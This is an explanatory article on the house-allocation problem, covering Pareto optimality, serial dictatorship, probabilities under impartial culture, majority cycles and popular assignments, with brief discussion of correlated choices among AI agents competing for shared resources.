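# Why agents with conflicting interests struggle to agree: the housing-board problem and the limits of voting

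## What is the housing-board problem?

The housing-board problem is how to divide scarce items among agents who each rank the items in their own order, when no authority can decide for them. In the smallest interesting version, three residents must agree on who gets which of three empty flats, a, b and c. Each resident needs one flat and has their own ranking of the three. There is no housing board to assign the flats, and the residents cannot pay one another as part of the agreement.

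"The housing-board problem" is an informal name for what researchers call "house allocation". Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, also call it "the assignment problem" and "two-sided matching with one-sided preferences", the last because residents have preferences about flats but flats have none about residents. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, credit the model to Hylland and Zeckhauser, who published it in 1979, and list dormitory rooms, parking spaces, offices and organs from deceased donors among its uses. They distinguish it from the "housing market", in which every agent already owns a house and may trade it. In house allocation nobody owns anything at the start, so no resident has a flat to fall back on if the talks fail.

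### The basic terms, on three flats

An agent is a participant with preferences, here a resident. A ranking is one agent's list of the items from best to worst, without ties. An assignment allocates exactly one item to each agent. Brandt and colleagues write (a, c, b) for the assignment in which agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets b. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments of three flats to three residents.

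How hard it is to agree on one of the six depends on the rankings. Three sets of rankings bring out the differences:

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rankings | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Mixed rankings | a, b, c | a, c, b | b, a, c |
| Distinct first choices | a first | b first | c first |

With distinct first choices the lower places in each ranking make no difference to the flats, because everyone can have a first choice.

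All of this assumes that residents judge an assignment only by their own flat, so Resident 1 is indifferent between (a, b, c) and (a, c, b). The assumption is standard, and *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) adopts it as the natural one for any number of agents and houses. But it can fail in real housing. In *Sequential and Swap Mechanisms for Public Housing Allocation*, Gross-Humbert, Benabbou and colleagues model tenants whose welfare depends partly on the make-up of the neighbourhood, and who therefore care who gets the flat next door.

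An assignment is Pareto-optimal when no other assignment would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Under the mixed rankings, the assignment (b, c, a) is not Pareto-optimal, even though it looks like a fair compromise because everyone gets their second choice. Resident 1 prefers a to b and resident 3 prefers b to a, so both would gain by swapping, and resident 2 would still have c. The swap produces (a, c, b), which gives two residents their first choice and one their second.

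Under the mixed rankings, three of the six assignments are Pareto-optimal: (a, c, b), (b, a, c) and (c, a, b). With distinct first choices, only the assignment that gives everyone their first choice is Pareto-optimal. Under the identical rankings, all six are, because one resident can move up the shared list only if another moves down. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, make the same observation for any number of agents. Pareto-optimality rules out only wasteful assignments, and there are none when the rankings are identical, so it doesn't help the three residents choose.

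In a serial dictatorship, the agents pick in a fixed order, each taking the best item left. Each "dictator" controls only one item. Suppose the residents with mixed rankings pick in the order 1, 2, 3. Resident 1 takes a, resident 2 takes c because a is gone, and resident 3 takes b. If the order is 2, 1, 3, resident 2 takes a, resident 1 takes b, and resident 3 gets c. Of the six possible orders, three lead to (a, c, b), two to (c, a, b) and one to (b, a, c).

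Those are also the three Pareto-optimal assignments. In general, as Brandt and colleagues recall, an assignment is Pareto-optimal if and only if some serial dictatorship produces it. Residents who want to avoid waste can therefore argue about who picks first instead of who gets which flat. Under mixed rankings, this may well leave them less to argue about, because three of the orders produce the same assignment. Under identical rankings, it gains them nothing, because a resident's place in the queue determines how good a flat they get.

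Serial dictatorship is also strategy-proof, meaning that no agent ever gains by misreporting its ranking. An agent's report does not affect which items are left when its turn comes, and a true report gets it the best of them. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) lists versions of the procedure used for college dormitories, school seats, army branches and undergraduate courses. When there is no reason to prefer one picking order, Sönmez and Ünver suggest drawing the order at random. The procedure is then called random serial dictatorship.

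Such a draw is sometimes called a "ballot", as in Singapore, where applicants for public flats "ballot" for a place in the queue. Because "ballot" can also mean a vote, the terms "vote" and "lottery" are clearer. A vote decides the outcome from people's preferences, whereas a lottery sets the picking order without regard to preferences, which matter only once people start picking.

### Assignment and common choice

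Now suppose a, b and c are three buildings, and the residents must all move into the same one. Their rankings can stay as they are, but the task becomes a common choice, in which one alternative applies to all agents. Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018), in *Markets for Public Decision-making*, distinguish the two tasks by what an agent's welfare depends on. When a group divides private goods, each agent's welfare depends only on the goods she receives. In a public decision, the group chooses one outcome that affects everybody.

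The rankings that make it easy to choose a shared building make it hard to assign separate flats, and vice versa. If all three residents have the same ranking, they agree on building a, but conflict over the flats is at its worst because only one of them can have flat a. If each resident has a different first choice, they can all have the flat they like best, but any building they choose leaves two of them preferring another. The mixed rankings cause an intermediate amount of conflict in both tasks. Residents 1 and 2 compete for flat a, and resident 3, who prefers building b, has to be persuaded or outvoted if the group moves into building a.

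Counting the Pareto-optimal outcomes quantifies the reversal. If there are many, the group still has many outcomes in dispute after removing the wasteful ones.

| | Identical rankings | Mixed rankings | Distinct first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal assignments of flats, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pareto-optimal buildings for everyone, out of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Different tastes can therefore explain why residents fail to agree on a building, but not why they fail to agree on who gets which flat. Discussion can even make it harder to agree on an assignment of flats. If a meeting convinces resident 3, who first wanted b, that a is the best flat, the residents' opinions become more alike but they move further from a settlement.

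Hamdan relies on the same fact in his study of school places and similar goods, where each object has its own priority order over the agents. Under identical preferences envy is certain, so a planner can only try to ensure that the envious agents lack a priority claim to what they envy. With three flats, whoever gets b envies the holder of a, and whoever gets c envies both of the others, so each of the six assignments produces three cases of envy. Hamdan finds that when agents' preferences are independent, a later picker need not envy an earlier one, though envy becomes more likely the further apart they are in the queue. He takes the identical case seriously because preferences over schools are strongly correlated in practice. Real rankings are rarely identical, but they tend to be similar when some items are plainly better than others.

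Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, build a scale of conflict from five fairness criteria, ordered from least to most demanding. The most demanding criterion a group can satisfy indicates how little its members' preferences conflict. The weakest criterion is met when each agent does at least as well as she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into shares and taking the last one left. That guarantee is what she could expect if everyone else had exactly her preferences, so the scale starts from identical preferences as the hard case. Envy-freeness, which requires that no agent prefer another's share to her own, is near the top. Of the three sets of rankings above, only the one with distinct first choices allows an envy-free allocation. Bouveret and Lemaître's agents receive bundles of objects and assign them numerical values,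 so not all of the scale applies when each agent receives one flat, but satisfying a more demanding criterion still indicates less conflict.

An assignment of items to agents can be written as a common choice. *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) does this item by item. Each item becomes a question, "who gets this?", with one possible answer per agent, and each answer has value only for the agent it names. Brandt and colleagues do it more directly, treating every complete assignment as one alternative. An agent is then indifferent between all assignments that give it the same item.

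With three flats, this means each resident sorts the six assignments into three pairs. Under the identical rankings, resident 1's favourite pair is (a, b, c) and (a, c, b), resident 2's is (b, a, c) and (c, a, b), and resident 3's is (b, c, a) and (c, b, a). The residents agree about every flat but have no favourite assignment in common, because each wants flat a. If their first choices were instead a, b and c respectively, all three favourite pairs would include (a, b, c).

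The residents' conflict arises from their personal stake in the outcome. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) studies voters who have opinions about a whole matching but are not part of it, such as managers who disagree over which applicant should get which internship. If the managers all held the same view, they would have nothing left to settle, whereas three residents who ranked the flats identically would still all want the same one.

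### What "decentralised" removes

Most of the literature assumes that somebody runs the procedure. Sönmez and Ünver describe a central planner, such as a college housing office or a school board, who collects the agents' preferences and applies a fixed rule to them. The housing-board problem is decentralised, meaning that it has no such planner, so the agents have no one to collect their rankings, break ties or enforce the result.

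Collecting the rankings can be hard because residents may have a motive to lie. In the mixed case, residents 1 and 2 both want flat a. If resident 3 takes b, whichever of them doesn't get a must live in c, which is resident 2's second choice and resident 1's last. There is a decent argument that resident 2 should give way, but it works only if everyone knows all three rankings. Resident 2 could avoid giving way by claiming to rank the flats a, b, c, the same as resident 1. Informal talks leave this motive to lie in place, but a board could remove it by running a serial dictatorship in an order fixed beforehand, since no false report could then help resident 2.

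*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a Cosmos Institute essay against top-down regulation, disputes that only a central authority can resolve conflicts of this kind. It argues that planners lack the practical, local knowledge that individuals have. This is a serious objection to a board that decides where people ought to live. It is much weaker against a board that asks residents for rankings and lets them pick in turn, because that board needs to know residents' preferences but not the reasons for them.

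Ties are a problem even when all the residents are honest. Under the identical rankings, nothing distinguishes one resident from another, yet one of them will get a and another will get c. Brandt and colleagues point out that, with two or more agents, no rule that always returns a single assignment can treat all agents alike and all items alike. If residents 1 and 2 exchange names, the list of rankings stays the same but the assignment changes, so a rule that ignores names would have to return both assignments. Something outside the rankings, such as seniority or a lottery, has to break the tie. A board can impose a tie-breaker, but residents without a board must first agree on one, and each of them can work out whom a given tie-breaker favours. With a lottery, they can't know this until the draw.

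Enforcement matters more when more residents are disappointed. If the residents all have different first choices, nobody has a reason to break the agreement. Under the mixed rankings, the allocation (a, c, b) leaves only resident 2 wanting another flat. Under the identical rankings, two of the three residents would prefer someone else's flat, and the one in c would swap with either neighbour. Without a board to enforce the agreement, those two may refuse to move in or demand that the talks start again.

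Damamme and colleagues found the same difficulty among software agents. A centralised procedure may suit these agents badly because exchanges that involve many of them at once are hard to coordinate and more likely to fail. People apply the housing case to AI because agents that share computing power, tasks or money are in the residents' position whenever one agent's share uses up what another wanted and no operator has authority over them all. The comparison would matter much more if general AI arrived as a decentralised economy of many specialised agents instead of a single system, a hypothesis that elsiejang1 describes in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*.

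## How quickly does agreement become unlikely as agents and items are added?

Three residents and three flats allow six assignments. With n residents and n flats, the first resident can have any of n flats, the second any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on down to the last. The number of assignments is therefore n × (n − 1) × … × 1, written n! and called "n factorial". This number grows so fast that a computer checking a billion assignments a second would need about 77 years to check them all for twenty residents and twenty flats.

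The length of the list is a poor guide to whether the residents can agree, because that depends on their rankings. Calculating probabilities therefore requires an assumption about how the rankings arise. The usual one, called impartial culture, is that each agent's ranking is drawn independently, with all possible rankings equally likely. Pritchard and Wilson (2022), in *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms*, call this the standard assumption for house allocation. It is a convenient baseline, although people's preferences for flats don't form this way.

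| | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible assignments, n! | 6 | 120 | 3,628,800 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chance that all first choices differ, n!/nⁿ | 0.22 | 0.038 | 0.00036 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance that all agents share one first choice, n¹⁻ⁿ | 0.11 | 0.0016 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Average number of different first choices | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 12.8 |

Each of the n residents can name any of the n flats as a first choice, which makes nⁿ equally likely combinations. In n! of these, every resident names a different flat, so everyone can have their first choice. The probability of this is therefore n!/nⁿ.

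The chance that all n residents have the same first choice is n¹⁻ⁿ, because each of the n − 1 residents after the first has a 1/n chance of naming the same thing. If the alternatives are buildings for the whole group, this is the chance that everybody wants the same one. With ten residents, it is 362,880 times smaller than the chance that all first choices differ, so residents with random tastes are much more likely to agree on separate flats than on a shared building. A group can choose a building without unanimity, though, since it may be content with a Condorcet winner, a building that beats every other in a two-way majority vote.

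### How many agents can get their first choice?

Complete harmony becomes very rare, but the number of disappointed residents grows more gently than the table's second row might suggest. Consider a single flat. One resident fails to rank it first with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n residents fail to do so with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. At least one resident therefore ranks it first with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Adding this up over the n flats gives the average number of different first choices:

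n(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ)

As n grows, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/e, about 0.37, so the average number of different items named approaches 63% of n. Pritchard and Wilson give an equivalent formula that adds up each agent's chance of naming an item that no earlier agent named. They also prove that the variance is never larger than the average. With 10,000 residents, the average is 6,321 and the standard deviation is at most about 80, so the count in a large group is almost always close to 63% of n.

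The largest number of residents who can get their first choice equals the number of different flats ranked first, because each of those flats can go to only one of the residents who want it most. On average, the best assignment gives a first choice to 70% of residents when there are three, 65% when there are ten and 64% when there are twenty. In a large group, most residents can therefore still get their first choice, although somebody will almost certainly miss theirs.

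A serial dictatorship does slightly worse, because a picker whose first choice has gone may take a flat that a later picker ranked first. The kth picker finds its first choice still free with probability (n − k + 1)/n, so ten residents get 5.5 first choices on average, compared with a possible 6.5. Pritchard and Wilson show that in large groups, half the agents get their first choice, two thirds get one of their top two and three quarters get one of their top three. In their "naive Boston" procedure, everyone bids for their first choice, then those who miss out bid for their second, and so on. The corresponding shares are 63%, 75% and 80%. These figures assume that agents bid truthfully, but unlike a serial dictatorship, the procedure isn't strategy-proof.

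So far, the numbers of agents and items have grown together. Adding only items makes agreement easier. If ten residents choose among 100 flats, their first choices all differ with probability 0.63, compared with 0.00036 for ten flats. With no spare flats, an assignment is free of envy only if everyone gets their first choice. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (2019) shows more generally that, if rankings are independent and uniformly random, an assignment without envy probably exists once the number of houses is at least some constant times n log n, where n is the number of agents. For large groups this is a modest surplus, since log n grows slowly.

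### Why votes for complete assignments scatter

Suppose ten residents vote on how to assign ten flats, and each writes down one complete assignment. A resident likes every assignment that gives them their first choice equally well. The other nine flats can go to the other nine residents in 9! = 362,880 ways, so each resident has 362,880 equally good favourites. With n residents and n flats, each resident has (n − 1)! favourites.

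Two residents with different first choices have no conflict, but their votes will still almost never coincide. If resident 1 wants flat a and resident 2 wants flat b, 8! = 40,320 assignments give both of them what they want. But if each votes at random for an assignment that gives them their own first choice, resident 1's assignment gives flat b to resident 2 with probability 1/9, and resident 2 then has a 1 in 362,880 chance of naming the same assignment. The probability that their votes match is therefore 1 in 3,265,920.

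Adding the other eight residents hardly helps. Under impartial culture, the chance that at least two of the ten votes match is about 1 in 80,000, so the likely result is ten assignments with one vote each. Even if all ten first choices differ, so that exactly one assignment would please everybody, each resident has only a 1 in 362,880 chance of voting for it.

The same difficulty arises in other votes on combinations of decisions. Lang and Xia's handbook chapter *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (2016) contrasts such votes with a presidential election, where the list of alternatives is short and simple. Endriss's lecture slides of the same title (2024) give an example in which 20 voters face ten yes-or-no questions and each votes for one of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers. There is about an 83% chance that no combination gets more than one vote, which leaves the outcome to the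 tie-breaking rule. With ten residents, the housing problem has half as many voters and over 3,500 times as many alternatives.

Asking voters to rank all the combinations would supply the missing information, but the number of possible rankings soon becomes unmanageable. Endriss calculates that six yes-or-no questions, which have 64 combinations, allow about 1.27 × 10⁸⁹ rankings. The housing-board problem is easier in this respect than voting on combinations in general because, as Brandt and colleagues point out, an agent's preferences over assignments can be described briefly. By ranking ten flats, a resident also ranks all 3,628,800 assignments, with many ties.

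The votes scatter because each resident has to name an assignment. If the ten residents named flats instead, they would see at once which first choices were compatible. Using their full rankings to compare assignments by majority vote also avoids the scattering, but it can lead to cycles in which every assignment loses to some other.

### What happens when rankings are correlated?

Impartial culture assumes that no flat is more popular than another and that residents' tastes are unrelated. Neither assumption is likely to hold if one flat has a balcony and another faces a wall. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, notes the same problem in labour markets, where workers with similar preferences all apply for the same jobs and coordination fails.

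A simple variation on the model shows how much this matters. Suppose each of ten residents ranks flat a first with some fixed probability, and is otherwise equally likely to rank any of the other nine flats first. At a probability of 10%, first choices are distributed as they are under impartial culture.

| Chance that a resident ranks a first | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different first choices | 6.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
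| Chance that all first choices differ | 0.00036 | 0.000009 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Chance that all residents share one first choice | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.35 |

At 90%, the group has about a one-in-three chance of being unanimous, which would immediately settle the choice of a shared building. But if the residents want separate flats, on average only two of the ten can get their first choice. Spare flats also stop helping when the rankings become identical, because one of any two residents will envy the other no matter how many flats are empty.

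Copies of one AI model seem likely to have correlated rankings. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name items from twelve categories, such as cities, colours and months. Some participants could give any valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows the share of pairs who gave the same answer.

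| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models did respond to the incentives, and they matched each other's choices much better than people did. They were worse at making different choices, which an assignment requires. Pairs of different models collided less often than pairs of copies of the same model, so mixing models helps, but it may not help enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models were more correlated with each other than with the truth, especially larger models and those from the same company.

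This is only indirect evidence about rankings, because naming a colour isn't the same as wanting a flat, and the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Models that reason before they answer were also better than the others at choosing different answers from one another. But the task was easier than the residents' task in one respect, because the players had no stake in which of them named which city. Residents who all want flat a have to end up with different flats and also decide who gives way.

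*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any finding of correlation depends on a baseline for what independent answers would look like. In the ten-resident example above, each resident draws a first choice independently, but with the same lean towards flat a. If the baseline already includes the popularity of a, there is no excess agreement. This is a good reason for caution about blaming shared training data. The residents' conflict remains whatever the cause of their preferences, because only one of them can have flat a.

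Agents can also crowd onto one option when they have no inherent preference between the options. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads, each slower the more agents used it. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the ideal of 60. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any one of those who stayed could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

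Groups of people who got the same message and warning stayed near an even split. Two other model families shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents without converging on one road. The GPT agents had the same goal with and without the warning, so their goal alone can't explain the crowding. They crowded because they reacted alike to the same sentence. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only 5 of 20 agents and travel times to the rest, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all 20 got travel times.

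In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running very small language models competed for a scarce resource. Identical agents that decided by independent coin flips overloaded it least. Identical agents that learned from experience could herd together and overloaded it most, with diverse agents in between. Johnson's conclusion that identical, simple agents do best seems to contradict the point above. However, the result favours independent choices, which copies of a model with the same instructions often fail to make.

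Correlation at the start may not last, either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports extreme agreement among AI agents on the first day of a freight market, but finds that the market's institutions determine whether it persists, because prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. The residents have no similar mechanism, since they can't pay one another and a flat doesn't become less attractive when nine people want it.

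### Finding an assignment without searching them all

Many of the n! assignments are not worth considering. Brandt and colleagues note that whenever two agents rank two houses in opposite orders, (n − 2)! assignments give each agent the one it likes less, and a swap would improve each of these assignments. With ten agents, a single such disagreement produces 40,320 wasteful assignments.

A serial dictatorship doesn't require listing the assignments. With twenty residents, the first looks through twenty flats, the second through nineteen, and so on, for 210 looks in total. The result is Pareto-optimal, and under impartial culture it is also quite good for most people. Pritchard and Wilson give the probability that the kth picker gets their sth choice. From these probabilities, we can calculate the average place of a resident's flat in their own ranking, which is 2.2 with ten residents, 2.8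 with twenty and about 6.5 with a thousand. The last picker fares much worse, because they are equally likely to get any place in their ranking, but the average rises far more slowly than n! does.

If all twenty residents rank the flats identically, the procedure still takes at most 210 looks, but the flats they receive have an average rank of 10.5, and no other assignment can improve on that. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments whether or not the rankings are identical, so a large number of assignments doesn't by itself prevent agreement. A faster search wouldn't help residents who all want the same flat.

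## Why does majority voting over complete assignments go in circles?

Residents who can't find an assignment that suits everyone might try comparing assignments two at a time. One resident proposes an assignment, another proposes an alternative, and the group keeps whichever more residents prefer. Each vote is easy, because residents only have to compare the flats they would get under each assignment, but the voting may never end.

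### A cycle among residents who agree about the flats

Suppose that all three residents rank the flats a, b, c, and that the group starts from (a, b, c).

| Current assignment | Challenger | For the change | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | (c, a, b) | Residents 2 and 3 | Resident 1 |
| (c, a, b) | (b, c, a) | Residents 1 and 3 | Resident 2 |
| (b, c, a) | (a, b, c) | Residents 1 and 2 | Resident 3 |

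The challenger wins 2 to 1 each time, and after three votes the group is back where it started. This is a majority cycle, a set of alternatives in which each loses to another, so none is final. The other three assignments form a second cycle, in which (a, c, b) loses to (c, b, a), which loses to (b, a, c), which loses to (a, c, b). A vote between assignments from different cycles is always a 1–1 tie, because they differ only by a swap between two residents. Each of the six assignments therefore loses to another.

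In the textbook example of a majority cycle, the Condorcet paradox, three voters rank three alternatives in different orders. The residents rank the flats in the same order but rank the assignments differently. Of the three assignments in the table, resident 1 likes (a, b, c) best, resident 2 likes (c, a, b) best and resident 3 likes (b, c, a) best. Their full rankings of these assignments reproduce the paradox. Brandt and colleagues note that majority cycles are even more frequent among assignments than in ordinary voting.

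The cycle gets harder to prevent as the group grows. If n residents rank the flats identically, then from any assignment, a proposal to move the holder of the best flat to the worst one and everyone else up one place wins by n − 1 votes to 1. With ten residents the vote is 9 to 1, so even an 80% supermajority threshold would not stop it. After ten such votes the original assignment returns, and each resident has voted for nine changes and gained nothing. Each vote moves nine residents up one place and one resident down nine, so the total doesn't change, but majority voting counts only how many people gain and ignores how much each person gains or loses.

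### Popular assignments

The group could stop voting if it found an assignment that no majority wanted to leave. An assignment is called popular if, compared with any other assignment, at least as many agents prefer it as prefer the other. It may tie with some rivals, unlike a Condorcet winner, which must beat them all. Peter Gärdenfors introduced this idea in 1975 for matchings between two groups of people who rank each other, and later researchers applied it to houses.

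Checking this definition directly would take 3,628,799 comparisons for ten residents. Abraham, Irving and colleagues, in *Popular Matchings*, found a much quicker test. Call an agent's best item among those that nobody ranks first its "fallback". If rankings have no ties, an assignment is popular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every item that somebody ranks first goes to someone.
- Every agent gets either its first choice or its fallback.

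With as many flats as residents, the first condition holds automatically, so only the second matters.

An assignment that passes is safe because any change would create at least as many losers as gainers, so it can't win a majority. A resident who would gain from a change must currently have their fallback, because nobody can improve on a first choice. Every flat they prefer to their fallback is somebody's first choice, so the flat they would move to currently belongs to a resident who ranks it first. That resident would lose it and be worse off. Different gainers would take different flats, so each would displace a different resident.

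An assignment that fails the test always loses to some other assignment. Suppose flat a is resident 1's first choice but belongs to resident 2, who prefers flat b. If resident 1 gets a, resident 2 gets b, and whoever had b moves into resident 1's old flat, two residents gain and at most one loses. If resident 1 had b, the two residents swap and nobody loses. A similar three-way move defeats an assignment that gives someone a flat worse than their fallback.

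Under the identical rankings from the first example, all three residents have flat a as their first choice and flat b as their fallback. A popular assignment would have to fit three residents into two flats, so none exists. The same happens in a group of any size whenever three residents share both a first choice and a fallback.

Under the mixed rankings, resident 1 ranks the flats a, b, c, resident 2 ranks them a, c, b, and resident 3 ranks them b, a, c. Flats a and b are each someone's first choice, so c is everyone's fallback. In a popular assignment, resident 3 must get b and residents 1 and 2 must split a and c, which leaves (a, c, b) and (c, a, b). The third Pareto-optimal assignment, (b, a, c), is not popular because resident 1 gets neither their first choice, a, nor the fallback, c. It loses 2 to 1 to (a, c, b). A vote between the two popular assignments is a tie, even though flat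 c is resident 1's last choice and resident 2's second.

A popular assignment can exist even when all agents share a first choice. In an example from Kondratev and Nesterov's *Minimal Envy and Popular Matchings* (2019), all four agents rank house a first. Two have b as their fallback, one has c, and one has d. Giving a to one of the two who share b, and giving everyone else their fallback, produces a popular assignment. Kondratev and Nesterov also connect popularity to fairness. When popular assignments exist, they are exactly the ones that first minimise the number of agents who envy anyone, and then minimise the number of those agents who envy each other.

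Abraham and colleagues report that if a popular assignment exists, at most two successive majority votes can reach one from any starting point, provided that someone proposes the right challengers. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that an assignment is popular if and only if no group of up to three agents would vote by majority to rearrange their own items. If random groups keep meeting and making such exchanges, they eventually reach a popular assignment if there is one, and otherwise the exchanges never settle. This would suit residents without a board, since nobody needs to collect all the rankings. But the outvoted member of a group of three has to hand over a flat, and nobody has the authority to make them do it.

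The test of Abraham and colleagues is fast because each agent cares only about its own item and any agent can use any item on its own. Boehmer and Dierking show that when voters care about the whole matching, even deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all large cases. *Pareto optimal and popular house allocation with lower and upper quotas* (Cseh, Friedrich and Peters, 2021) shows that finding a popular assignment is also NP-hard when some items, such as student projects, need at least two users.

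### Why large groups rarely have a popular assignment

Under impartial culture, a simple count shows why large groups fail the test. With n residents and n flats, about 63.2% of the flats are someone's first choice. That leaves n/e flats, or 36.8%, that nobody ranks first. Each resident's fallback is equally likely to be any one of these, so the chance that a particular one is nobody's fallback is

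(1 − e/n)ⁿ

which approaches e⁻ᵉ, about 0.066, as n grows. The other 93.4% of these flats, which make up 34.4% of all flats, are someone's fallback. First choices and fallbacks together therefore account for only 97.6% of the flats. In a popular assignment nobody can live in the remaining 2.4%, but every flat has to house someone. With 1,000 residents, about 976 flats are usable and the group is about 24 short.

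In a small group the average shortfall is less than one flat, so whether a popular assignment exists depends on chance. Abraham and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases with ten agents and ten items, and found a popular assignment in 556 of them. With 100 agents and 100 items, they found none in 1,000 cases.

Spare flats can solve the problem. *Random Popular Matchings* (Mahdian, 2006) proved that a popular assignment almost certainly exists in a large group if there are more than about 1.42 items per agent. Below that ratio, one almost certainly doesn't exist, though the paper only sketched the proof of this part.

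By the same calculation, about 103 flats for every 100 residents would provide enough first choices and fallbacks overall, so the total count can't explain why the threshold is as high as 1.42. The remaining obstacle is local crowding. Each flat can be drawn as a point, and each resident as a line from their first choice to their fallback. Every resident must get a flat at one end of their line, so a connected cluster works only if it has no more lines than points.

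With α flats per resident, a flat is the first choice of 1/α residents on average, and a flat that nobody ranks first is the fallback of e^(1/α)/α residents on average. If the product of these two averages exceeds 1, the clusters join into one giant cluster that contains too many residents. With as many flats as residents, the product is e, about 2.7. It falls to 1 when α²e^(−1/α) = 1, which gives Mahdian's ratio of about 1.42 flats per resident.

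How far do these results depend on impartial culture and strict, complete rankings?

- **Identical rankings:** Spare flats don't help at all. Even with 100 flats, three residents who rank them identically have only one first choice and one fallback between them.
- **Ties:** Indifference makes popular assignments much more common. When Abraham and colleagues gave each item on a list an 80% chance of tying with the one above it, they found popular assignments in all 1,000 cases with ten agents and in 759 of 1,000 with 100 agents. They think that ties are likely in practice, which is a good reason not to treat the strict case as typical.
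- **Short lists:** Ruangwises and Itoh (2016), in *Random Popular Matchings with Incomplete Preference Lists*, studied agents who list only a fixed number of items. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.34 items per agent for lists of five and 1.24 for lists of four. However, an agent with a short list may end up with nothing, and every resident needs a flat.

An assignment that isn't popular may still lose only narrowly. Ruangwises and Watanabe (2014), in *Random Almost-Popular Matchings*, consider assignments whose margin of defeat never exceeds a given share of all agents. With equal numbers of agents and items, their formulas imply that a large group almost certainly has no assignment that always keeps this margin below 1.2%, but almost certainly has one that never loses by more than about 37%. The second figure follows because some assignment gives about 63% of the residents their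 first choice, and they would never vote for a change. A rule that required more than half of all residents to support a change would therefore protect this assignment, though it would protect no assignment if all residents had identical rankings, since a challenger could then win by 9 votes to 1.

### Power over the order of the votes

If every assignment loses to some other, the result depends on which votes take place and when they stop. Four residents who all rank the flats a, b, c, d show how someone could exploit this. They start from (a, b, c, d), and resident 2 would like to exchange flats with resident 1. A direct vote on the exchange would be a 1–1 tie. Resident 2 proposes three other votes instead:

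| Vote | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (d, a, b, c) | Wins 3 to 1 |
| 2 | (c, a, d, b) | Wins 2 to 1 |
| 3 | (b, a, c, d) | Wins 2 to 1 |

After the third vote, resident 2 has flat a, resident 1 has flat b, and the other two have the flats they started with. A clear majority supported each step, yet the result is the exchange that could not have won a vote by itself. When four or more residents rank the flats identically, similar sequences of votes can lead from any assignment to any other.

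The "top cycle" is the set of assignments that a chain of majority comparisons can reach from every starting point. In each comparison, a challenger may replace the current assignment if at least as many agents prefer the challenger as prefer the current assignment. In ordinary voting, the top cycle can contain any number of alternatives, but Brandt and colleagues prove that with five or more agents and equally many houses, it can have only five sizes.

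| Assignments in the top cycle | When this happens | Chance with ten residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All first choices differ | 0.04% |
| 2 | Two residents share a first choice and all other first choices differ. The two also share a second choice, which nobody ranks first. | 0.02% |
| n! − 2 | Neither of the cases above applies. Two residents share a last choice and all other last choices differ. The two also share a second-to-last choice, which nobody ranks last. | 0.02% |
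| n! − 1 | Neither of the first two cases applies, and all last choices differ | 0.04% |
| n! | All other rankings | 99.9% |

The chances in the table follow from the conditions, assuming impartial culture. In the first case, the single assignment gives everyone their first choice. In the second, the residents only have to settle which of two people gets the better of two flats. In both cases, the top cycle contains exactly the Pareto-optimal assignments. In every other case, it leaves out only the one assignment that gives everyone their last choice or, when two residents share a last choice, the two that come closest to doing so. Brandt and colleagues checked all rankings for five agents by computer, then proved that the result holds for larger groups.

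A group can therefore vote its way from a good assignment to a terrible one. In a small example with the mixed rankings, the group starts from (a, c, b), which gives residents 1 and 3 their first choice and resident 2 their second. It then moves to (c, a, b), (b, a, c), (a, b, c) and finally (c, b, a). Each step is a swap that one resident wants and another opposes, so each vote is a 1–1 tie. Residents 1 and 2 end up with their last choice and resident 3 with their second, so all three are worse off than at the start.

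Brandt and colleagues give a seven-agent example in which the top cycle includes an assignment that is not Pareto-optimal and gives many agents their least preferred house. The chain leading to it includes steps in which some agents gain a little and others lose a lot, but each agent's vote counts equally.

Much of this power depends on how the group treats ties. The assignment (a, c, b) is popular, so no vote could replace it if a challenger had to win outright. The theorem therefore overstates the danger for a group that keeps the current assignment after a tie. But this rule protects only popular assignments, and large groups with strict random rankings almost never have one. The rule would not have changed the results of the four residents' votes, which were all won outright.

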